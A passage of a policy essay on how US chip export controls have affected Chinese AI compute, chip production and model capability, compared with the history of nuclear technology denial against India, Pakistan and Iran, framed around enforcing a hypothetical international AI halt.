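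Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, writes in *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* that none of the planning documents announces a massive new subsidy program, although the surrounding discussion suggests that Beijing is more willing to consider one. It also says the state can do only so much to speed up chip development, because more money can't always shorten the time engineers need.

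The plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute. Most of the policy is about using AI in factories, hospitals, government and consumer devices. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* describes the priority as broad deployment of practical applications, rather than an exclusive focus on the frontier.

The plan says only that China will "explore" ways of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI. The government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention it. In the DigiChina forum, the writer Johanna Costigan adds that the Chinese term for AGI emphasizes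 AI with many uses more than AI with a humanlike mind. Neither the plan nor the work report makes superintelligence a national goal.

China's largest proposed spending on AI is for data centers. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that officials were in the early stages of drafting a plan to spend about two trillion yuan over five years on a national network of computing centers. State telecoms companies would run most of the centers, government bonds would provide much of the money, and local suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips.

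Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), published the next day, pointed out that officials had projected the same total in January 2025, when they expected their guidelines on data infrastructure to bring in about two trillion yuan of investment over five years. The figure therefore can't be a response to the tighter US rules of 2026. It averages roughly $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies were set to invest $760 billion in 2026. Chinese data centers are cheaper to build, and the total excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Even so, the state's contribution is small for a country said to be racing to superintelligence.

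The 80 percent rule is even clearer evidence that Beijing is accepting slower AI development in exchange for a stronger chip industry. Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips that Washington is now willing to sell, whereas a government that wanted the most capable AI as soon as possible would buy every good chip on offer. Beijing's choice could still make sense if it wants superintelligence eventually and expects Washington to cut it off again, but it would be strange if Beijing thought the race would be over in two or three years.

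The controls may have changed what Chinese AI developers work on, whether or not they changed the size of the effort. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* measured how often developers copied open-source language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in order to work on them. Around major US policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 (about one extra copy every seven weeks) for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The paper also finds that Chinese research shifted after 2022 towards methods that need less compute. This shift resembles how industries outside China responded when rare earths became scarce. However, the paper shows only an association, and Chinese interest in language models was growing for many other reasons.

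### Who directs the AI companies

Private companies build China's best-known AI models. Sun says the state uses cheap power and public contracts to make the choices it favors profitable, rather than telling companies which models to build or which chips to adopt. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. Costigan thinks officials have let companies know that they may pursue AGI, but not at the expense of everything else.

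The government has financial influence over some of these firms. Chen finds state money in the financing of DeepSeek, Zhipu and hardware companies such as the memory-chip maker CXMT. But investing in a firm does not necessarily mean directing its research, and Chen describes the investments as diversified and made through national funds, local governments, state companies and private managers. A single crash project would more likely concentrate people and compute in one place.

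Chinese companies also publish many of their models for anyone to download, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping called for more open-source development. Encouraging this would make much more sense if the government wanted to spread useful AI through the economy and win foreign users than if it thought those companies were close to a decisive weapon.

None of this rules out a secret superintelligence project. The EUV laboratory shows that Beijing can keep a project secret for years, and it would be very unlikely to announce another in a five-year plan. An attempt to build superintelligence would probably be harder to hide than a single EUV machine, because it would need a large share of China's scarce AI chips and many of its best-known researchers. The available evidence suggests that China has a crash program for some chip technologies, a large but less urgent program to spread the use of AI, and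 private companies working at the frontier with state support.

China plans to connect its scattered data centers into a computing network by 2028, mostly under state operators. The network's stated purpose is to make compute cheaper and reduce waste, but it would also make it much easier for the government to pool chips for one training run. If a threat from a halt coalition convinced Beijing that superintelligence was worth a crash program, much of the organization needed to run one would already exist.

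## How much chip controls have slowed Chinese AI

China's government and companies put far more money and urgency into chips than they did in 2018, but that doesn't show how capable their AI has become. The controls deny Chinese factories the best chipmaking machines, so they make fewer and weaker chips. AI companies then have less compute, so training takes longer and models come out later. The shortfall is enormous in chipmaking but much smaller in the AI models, which is why critics and defenders of the controls can both cite impressive figures.

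### Machines and chips

ASML has never shipped an EUV lithography machine to China, so SMIC prints its most advanced chips with an older type of machine, going over the same layer several times, which is slower and riskier. According to Epoch AI's 2026 analysis of Huawei's chip plans, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. SMIC probably won't get past the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

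A chipmaker can partly make up for this with bigger chips, but a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei made the two pieces of silicon in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, about 40 percent smaller than those in the previous chip, probably so that SMIC would have to throw fewer away. The Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, from 2022, and about a seventh as much as Nvidia's B300.

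Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips that year, only about 240,000 of them with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half would use a slower, more ordinary type, and the rest would use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

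Those 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, or 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates 4 percent for 2026, generously assuming that Huawei makes two million chips. It projects 2 percent for 2027 even if Huawei doubles production again, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

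These percentages show how small Chinese production is, but not how much the controls have reduced it. Without controls, Huawei could have ordered its chips from TSMC and its memory from South Korea, but it would also have had to compete with Nvidia for every Chinese customer. Huawei gets more orders because of the bans on selling chips to China, but the bans on selling equipment and memory make it harder to fill them.

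Chinese chipmakers currently have plenty of orders. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. SMIC makes many kinds of chip, so the 98 percent figure covers much more than AI. But if its advanced lines are as busy as the rest, a tighter embargo on Nvidia chips would bring Huawei more customers without giving it any more chips to sell. The argument that an embargo backfires by enlarging the home market for Chinese chips depends on SMIC adding production lines, which equipment controls slow down.

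Chinese memory production is growing quickly. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and Nvidia's chips provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte. Together, these create a gap of nearly 200-fold in the compute that each company's legal memory supplies can support. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory shrinks to 11-fold, but its lead in compute per gigabyte grows to 9-fold, so the overall gap is still about 100-fold. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

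If China made the equivalent of between half and four fifths of Nvidia's 2026 output every year, it would still be far behind in an open race. Under a halt, the same output would be alarming because the coalition would no longer be moving ahead.

### How much compute Chinese companies have

Chinese AI companies have much more compute than Huawei alone could supply. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025. She estimates that data centers abroad supply roughly 30 percent of Chinese firms' AI compute. Before the November 2026 rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this rented compute would grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

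If both estimates are right, Chinese firms have about 3.3 million H100-equivalents and would have 2.3 million if they lost all the compute they rent. With compute growing fourfold a year, the delay formula gives a setback of about three months. The loss would probably grow during 2027, as firms went without the extra 1.8 million they had expected to rent. However, they may keep some of the rented compute if Washington grants licenses for it.

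Beijing has caused part of the shortage itself. According to a Reuters report that Kok and colleagues cite, it withheld approval for about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to enter the mainland from Hong Kong. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the shipment had about two thirds of the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026. If Beijing withheld approval because of American pressure, the backlash has so far left Chinese AI companies with less compute.

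Chinese companies also spend less than American ones. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the two companies together made about $20 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026. That is roughly $80 billion a year, about a tenth of what the largest American cloud companies were set to invest in 2026. Tencent and Alibaba would surely have spent more if they could have bought the best chips, but China would probably have had less compute than the United States even without controls.

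### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium Group's two scenarios also cover the compute gap between US and Chinese firms before 2030. In the strict scenario, Washington enforces its limits on rented compute, cracks down on chip smuggling and withdraws the licenses for H200 sales. This doubles the gap in 2027 from 6x to 12x. In the transactional scenario, the gap peaks at 7x in 2027.

| | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
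|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |
| Extra delay from strict enforcement | 4.7 months | 10.6 months | 4.4 months |

Rhodium Group gives only the ratios. The months come from the delay formula, assuming fourfold growth again and the same amount of US compute under both policies.

Each column of Rhodium's estimates also assumes that Chinese chip production turns out equally well whichever policy Washington chooses. Those who expect controls to delay China and those who expect a backlash disagree about this. If a backlash turned weak production into strong production, the gap would be 5x under either policy by 2030, and there would be no extra delay. If enforcement instead keeps out the machines and parts that strong production needs, the gap is 17x under the stricter policy and 3x under the looser one, and the delay is 15 months.

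Even then, China would have had much less compute in 2027, which matters most if the race is short. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the influence of technology executives in the White House rises and falls. Beijing would keep pursuing self-reliance in any case.

### Slower training

Tencent was short of compute before the November rule. In August 2026 its head of cloud services, Dowson Tong, wrote in an internal publication that a severe shortage had slowed model training and product development, according to *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑* (2026), a report from the Chinese business-news site 每经网. Tong was answering critics who thought Tencent had been slow in AI, so he had a reason to blame the shortage. He also mentioned that the company had rebuilt its Hunyuan model several times.

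Two days after BIS filed the rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the next version of Hunyuan would take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he told analysts, as Ganglani reports. Tencent expected this delay even though its capital spending that quarter was more than six times what it had been a year earlier. Lau also predicted that the controls would speed up China's chip industry in the long run.

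The rule does less to stop companies from running the models they already have. Tencent's strategy chief, James Mitchell, said its cloud business mostly runs existing models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Lau said that Tencent was using compute more efficiently every year and that the training method for its Hy4 model was already very efficient, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026).

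Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was more optimistic. He said it was too early to know how the rule would affect the company's Qwen models. He also said chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, could already support training very large models, and that T-Head would raise production in 2027 or 2028. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the stock market, which gives Wu a reason to speak well of its chips. He still expected the rule to affect Alibaba's products in the coming year, and Kok and colleagues report that he might scale back the company's long-term target for data centers.

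Start-ups may suffer more, because they own fewer data centers and would have to rent from their rivals. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months and expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With a one-year gap, the first model would be six months late and the second a year late.

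Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026. People familiar with the work told The Business Times that the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the model was already late because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which rivals train a model on the answers of a stronger one. Chip controls therefore don't account for all of the delays of late 2026.

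### How far behind the models are

A gap in months is the time between the releases of a Chinese model and an American model that was about as good. Its length depends heavily on how researchers decide which models are equally good.

CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. It gave models the same tests and estimated each one's ability from which questions it got right. CAISI chose the questions in advance, covering cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek itself had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind.

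The choice of test matters because the best models now get similar scores on the easier ones. On a set of mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On an unpublished software test that CAISI built, they scored 44 and 78 percent.

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests, gives a similar figure over a longer period. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but this comparison is between open and closed models, not between countries.

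Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap seems to have narrowed while Washington was tightening the controls.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, led some observers to conclude that the gap between Chinese and American models had almost disappeared. K3 beat the best American models in one ranking of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. The article cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that China had caught up, and a ranking in which K3 trailed only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's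 GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

K3 did much worse when government testers asked it to break into computers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never took full control of a target in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a web browser's engine, while the strongest American models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the American models. The assessment doesn't estimate how many months behind K3 is. For judging a halt, though, these harder tests are probably a better guide than easier ones, since dangerous AI would have to do long and difficult work that no developer had prepared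 it for.

Some widely quoted figures measure the gap in test scores instead of time. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March and called the gap "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence put the lead at 6 percent in June, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These percentages can shrink just because leading models are nearing the maximum score, so they are a poor measure of how long a follower needs to catch up.

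*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing but at parity with China in AI models. The delay formula partly explains how China can be so far behind in chips and so close in models. If capability depends only on chips and compute grows fourfold a year, a sixfold shortage of compute amounts to a delay of about 15 months. If better algorithms raise the combined growth rate to 25-fold a year, the figure used earlier, the same shortage amounts to a delay of less than seven months, which is close to what CAISI and Epoch AI measure.

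National compute totals can also mislead, because each company trains its models using only its own chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China has 15 percent of the world's compute and puts two thirds of it into one project. That project would have 10 percent of the world's compute, compared with 15 to 20 percent for the leading American project.

The measured gap between American and Chinese public models is seven or eight months. Unless China would otherwise have overtaken the United States, chip controls have delayed its public models by roughly that much at most. The delay is probably shorter, because American companies also started ahead and spend more. But this limit applies only while China has a leader to learn from, which it would not have during a halt.

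### Whether scarcity made Chinese AI more efficient

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that learned to use limited hardware more efficiently. According to its technical report, it trained its December 2024 model, V3, on 2,048 H800s, the chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the October 2022 rules. H800s exchange data with one another more slowly than H100s do, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that hid much of the delay by moving data while the chips were calculating. They also did much of the arithmetic at lower precision and designed the model to use only about 6 percent of its parameters to process each word. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

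DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, a week after Washington published the AI Diffusion Rule. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) describes American policy swinging from extreme confidence to self-doubt in that week. Critics of the controls concluded that a shortage of chips had forced Chinese engineers to find methods that richer American companies did not need to look for. The shift in Chinese research after 2022 towards methods that need less compute fits this account.

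Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied later that month in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about fourfold a year for everyone. People were comparing V3 with American models about a year old, and he thought V3 was worse than those models by the equivalent of a twofold difference in training cost. V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much to train, so he judged it to be on the normal trend at best. He said the difference this time was that a Chinese company had been first to demonstrate the expected saving.

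Amodei's estimate of the trend was not especially high, even though his company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for stricter controls. Epoch AI's later best guess was a tenfold gain each year from algorithms alone, which would make DeepSeek's V3 look even more ordinary.

His reply is strong against the claim that DeepSeek had made chips unimportant, but weaker against the claim that scarcity had made DeepSeek more inventive, because a company with poor chips might have fallen below the trend if it had not been forced to work harder. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng gave defenders of the controls some support in a 2024 interview, when he said the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

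Any advantage in running costs was modest by 2026. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on seven tests. V4 Pro was cheaper on five, and across all seven it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. CAISI used the prices the companies charge, which may differ from what the models cost to run.

Defenders of the controls also point out that an efficient method helps anyone who learns it. If a new technique triples what each chip can do, a country with six times as many chips still has six times the effective compute. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too. Epoch AI makes the same point about methods that need less memory, which would ease the memory shortages of both Huawei and Nvidia.

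This argument works well for a race but poorly for a halt. Coalition members would have stopped training, so they would gain nothing from a tripling of algorithmic efficiency, while an outside state would need only a third as many chips to reach the dangerous level. If denying a state chips does push its engineers towards better algorithms, a halt coalition has more reason to worry about that than the US government has had.

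### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese companies have trained some models wholly on Chinese hardware. Huawei's researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained the 718-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 Ascend chips, and that it performed about as well as R1. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. Epoch AI's 2025 article *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, but could train on Chinese ones at extra cost if they had to.

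DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's programming tools are years behind Nvidia's. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them, and its newest system links 8,192 where Nvidia's links 72. But distant chips in such a large system have to share connections, so it works well only when the software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips.

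The controls may help Huawei improve its software. Developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei's programmers learn what to fix from each failed run. Learning this way requires customers but not lithography machines, so the controls may backfire soonest in software. Epoch AI thinks the process has barely begun, since Chinese companies still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

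A model trained on Huawei's chips may still depend on foreign supplies. Analysts who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, found silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

### Leaks in the controls

Chinese companies have used stockpiles, smuggling and rented compute to get access to chips or parts that the controls were supposed to deny them. They have therefore never had to build models under a strict embargo. Chinese models are close to American ones, but this is weak evidence that denying chips fails, because much of the compute behind the Chinese models came from American-designed chips.

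Some leaks can last longer than others. The memory stockpile is nearly gone, and the November rule targets rented compute. Smuggling may continue, but Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's even if it smuggled ten times as much memory that year as Chinese suppliers could provide. That would still be about 11 million H100-equivalents, which a halt coalition could not ignore.

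Distillation also gets around chip controls, by supplying knowledge from American models instead of chips. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that an American official told Reuters industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The article also includes a warning from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. If the official is right, Chinese developers would find it much harder to improve their models once a halt had stopped American models from improving.

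In late November, Ahmed (2026) estimated in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as the chip rule and the measures against distillation took effect together, only slightly more than the eight months CAISI had measured in April. The larger effects should appear in 2027, when Chinese companies will have little stockpiled memory left and less compute to rent, and T-Head's extra production will only just be starting.

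## What technology denial did to the nuclear programs of India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea

The chip controls on China are only a few years old, but suppliers have withheld nuclear technology since the 1950s, long enough for several determined states to get around the restrictions. The main agreement behind these restrictions is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Most states have joined it and promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects them.

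A note to MIRI's draft AI treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, draws a comparison with the NPT, crediting it with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. But India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed, and North Korea, which signed and later left, still acquired weapons. The note considers a single superintelligence outside the treaty as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, a coalition enforcing an AI halt could not accept four states eventually succeeding, and the length of each delay matters a great deal.

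A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. States make plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the used fuel in a reprocessing plant. They usually enrich uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that concentrate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. Civilian nuclear power uses much of the same equipment, so a supplier can never be sure what a buyer will do with it. A state that loses one of these two routes to a bomb can still succeed by the other.

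### India

India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from the CIRUS research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor on condition that India use it only for peaceful purposes, and the United States had attached the same condition to the reactor's heavy water, according to Abraham and Ramana. India, which had refused to join the NPT, called the test a peaceful explosion.

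Canada responded by ending nuclear cooperation with India. The main exporting countries also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which NTI's *Pakistan Nuclear Overview* dates to 1975, to agree on what they would refuse to sell. These measures came too late to prevent India's first nuclear explosion, but they came while India was still building up its nuclear power program. A Canadian-built power reactor in Rajasthan had started in 1973 and became the model for later Indian reactors outside international inspection, according to Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*. The second reactor at the site started in 1981 and the next two in 2000, but this 19-year gap exaggerates the delay because India built reactors elsewhere in the meantime.

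The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reports that Indian scientists struggled for years to master the Canadian technology before they could copy it, and that a lack of fuel and technology upgrades held the program back for decades. In 1969 India's planners forecast 43,500 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but the country had about 2,700 by then.

The cut-off can't explain all of that shortfall, because India kept missing its targets after the cut-off ended. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India in 2008, and Canada signed a new nuclear agreement with it in June 2010. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*, the Indian parliament heard in December 2011 that 14,600 megawatts by 2020–21 was a more realistic target. India had less than half of that by then, even though it could buy foreign uranium and reactors. Slow construction and a liability law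 that deterred foreign suppliers were enough to make it miss the target.

Technology denial hurt the weapons program much less. In 1985 India started up Dhruva, a larger research reactor designed and built by its own engineers, and no foreign supplier had any claim over how India used the reactor's plutonium. India still did not build an arsenal for more than a decade after 1974. George Perkovich, who wrote a history of the Indian bomb, attributes this mainly to domestic politics and the doubts of India's prime ministers, and less to foreign pressure.

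Technology denial redirected India's effort towards replacing what other countries no longer supplied, and probably delayed its power program by a decade or more. It did little to slow the weapons program, because India already had a reactor, a reprocessing plant and a working bomb design. A halt coalition would have the same difficulty slowing any state that had trained a nearly dangerous model before losing its supply of chips.

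### Pakistan

Pakistan decided to build a bomb before anyone tried to deny it the means. In 1965 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who later led the country, said that if India built one, Pakistanis would eat grass or go hungry to get their own. Carnegie's *Eating Grass* (2012), a summary of a talk by the retired Pakistani brigadier Feroz Khan, describes the 1950s and 1960s as a reluctant phase that ended with defeat by India in 1971. According to Dawn, Bhutto told a meeting of scientists on January 20, 1972, that Pakistan needed the bomb and gave them three years to build it.

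ThePrint doubts the official Pakistani story that the country began pursuing weapons only in 1974, after India's test. NTI says the Indian test played a significant role in motivating Pakistan, but notes that the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission had set up a weapons task force two months before the test. On either account, the motive came from India, not from the suppliers.

#### The French plant

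Pakistan's atomic energy commission planned to use plutonium. In 1973 it began negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from a French firm, but the export controls that followed India's test soon slowed its work. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified American documents, describes how Washington pressed France and Pakistan to drop the deal. Washington cut off development aid to Pakistan in September 1977. France offered to redesign the plant so that its product would be useless for weapons. When General Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Prime Minister Bhutto, refused the change, the French concluded that he wanted a bomb and backed out. Pakistan announced the cancellation on August 23, 1978.

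By then Pakistan had another route well under way. Around 1975 the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had come home from the Netherlands with stolen centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers. He bought parts one at a time instead of complete machines, which made the purchases harder to recognize. The centrifuge program was about three years old when France withdrew, so the cancellation did not drive Pakistan to centrifuges, though it did leave them as the only quick way to a bomb.

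American intelligence was watching the wrong route to a Pakistani bomb. In April 1978 a CIA study judged that if the French deal fell through, the odds of any Pakistani explosive program would "sharply diminish", and that even a very crude device was probably many years away. Within months, British customs officers had noticed a pattern of suspicious purchases. In January 1979 American analysts expected Pakistan to test a uranium weapon by 1983 or, more likely, 1984. A coalition that measured an outside state's AI progress only by its stock of advanced chips could similarly miss progress made through better algorithms or large numbers of older chips.

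Denying individual parts sometimes helped Pakistan learn. British officials acted too late to stop a sale of the electrical inverters that centrifuges need, and Pakistani engineers soon worked out how to make their own. The engineers also lacked the Dutch designs for preventing the vibrations that made centrifuges crash, so they had to solve that problem themselves. In January 1979 US intelligence thought export controls could only "marginally complicate" the program, because Pakistan had probably already acquired the critical technology.

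#### How much time denial bought

A. Q. Khan later claimed that Pakistan could assemble a device by 1984. Bhutto's deadline, nine years earlier, was never realistic for a poor country with few trained engineers, so an American estimate from December 1975 is a better comparison. It gave 1978 as the earliest date for a Pakistani device if the country had a reprocessing plant, which suggests that losing the plant delayed Pakistan by up to six years. The true delay was probably shorter, because the estimate gave the dates that were technically possible if everything went well. It also gave 1978 for Argentina and 1980 for Yugoslavia, and neither country ever built a bomb.

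Denial had a much larger effect on Pakistan's plutonium program. Pakistan did not start building a reactor to produce plutonium until 1986, and the reactor began operating in 1998, 25 years after the talks with France began. The talks still gave Pakistani engineers design knowledge and time to start buying parts for a small reprocessing laboratory before Washington put more pressure on European suppliers.

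Other countries also weakened the embargo. NTI reports that from the late 1970s China supplied centrifuge equipment, warhead designs and highly enriched uranium. When an American envoy asked British, French, Dutch and West German officials in November 1979 to take a tougher line, he found "little enthusiasm".

#### Sanctions and the Afghan war

The United States cut off aid again in April 1979 over the centrifuges. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan to get weapons to the Afghan resistance, so President Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 the Reagan administration and Congress waived the sanctions for five years, on conditions that included Pakistan not testing a nuclear device.

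That summer, the State Department's intelligence staff thought Pakistan was "probably capable of producing a workable device", although it still needed the uranium, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) describes how US agents arrested a Pakistani in July 1987 for trying to buy a special steel for centrifuges. A month later, an American official told Zia that the centrifuge plant had enriched uranium above 90 percent, although Zia had promised to stay below 5. Even so, President Reagan continued the aid. Dawn notes that Washington banned it only in 1990, soon after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

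The United States had suspended its economic pressure for most of the years Pakistan spent finishing its bomb. Pakistan did not test a weapon while the aid lasted, which could mean the condition on the aid worked. But it went another eight years without testing after the aid stopped, so India's restraint may have mattered more.

Historians disagree about how international pressure affected Pakistan's nuclear program. Feroz Khan's *Eating Grass*, a history of the program, argues that international opposition made the bomb an even bigger matter of national resolve. Declassified documents give this some support. In August 1978, Pakistan's foreign policy chief, Agha Shahi, told the Americans that even a private promise not to reprocess plutonium was politically impossible. Other historians think a firmer policy could have stopped the program. The Dutch probably had the best chance in 1975, when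 they suspected A. Q. Khan of spying but did not stop him. Historians still dispute whether the Americans and British had a similar chance.

Both views can be right. The pressure may have hardened Pakistani opinion, but the program had been a top priority since 1972, and little extra effort can be traced to the pressure. Denial delayed the targeted route to a bomb by many years and the bomb itself by perhaps a few.

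### Iran

Iran lost its main nuclear suppliers after the 1979 revolution. The West German company building two power reactors at Bushehr left them unfinished, and over the next two decades the United States persuaded other countries not to take its place. Argentina cancelled sales of fuel-making equipment in 1992. Russia agreed to finish a reactor at Bushehr but in 1995 dropped a plan to supply centrifuges. In 1997 China gave up building a plant to prepare uranium for enrichment, but Iran kept the plans and built the plant itself.

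Iran began secret work on centrifuges in the mid-1980s, before most of these refusals, and A. Q. Khan's network supplied the technology. Some analysts think Iran would have been content with imported fuel and foreign inspectors if the United States had allowed other countries to sell to it. Others see the secrecy as evidence that Iran wanted a weapon from early on. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organized weapons program until 2003 (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny*). Iran's leaders insist that the program has always been peaceful.

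#### From hundreds of centrifuges to 19,000

In 2006 Iran had a few hundred centrifuges. The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions that December and added more until 2010, and in 2012 the United States and Europe sanctioned Iran's oil exports and banks. By 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges. Critics of sanctions often treat this growth as proof of backlash.

The number of centrifuges Iran installed is weaker evidence than it seems that pressure sped up its nuclear program. Iran told inspectors in 2003, before any UN sanctions over the program, that its main enrichment plant at Natanz was designed to hold about 50,000 centrifuges. By 2013 it had installed fewer than half of them. Only about half of the installed machines were enriching uranium, and nearly all were an unreliable type based on Pakistan's early designs. Iran had better models but struggled to import the special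 steel and carbon fiber needed to make them in quantity. The number of machines therefore measures Iran's effort better than its capability, and Iran had planned part of that effort before the sanctions.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran reduced its installed centrifuges to about 6,100 and could use 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. It also agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. In return, the other parties lifted most nuclear-related sanctions. American officials estimated that the deal increased the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

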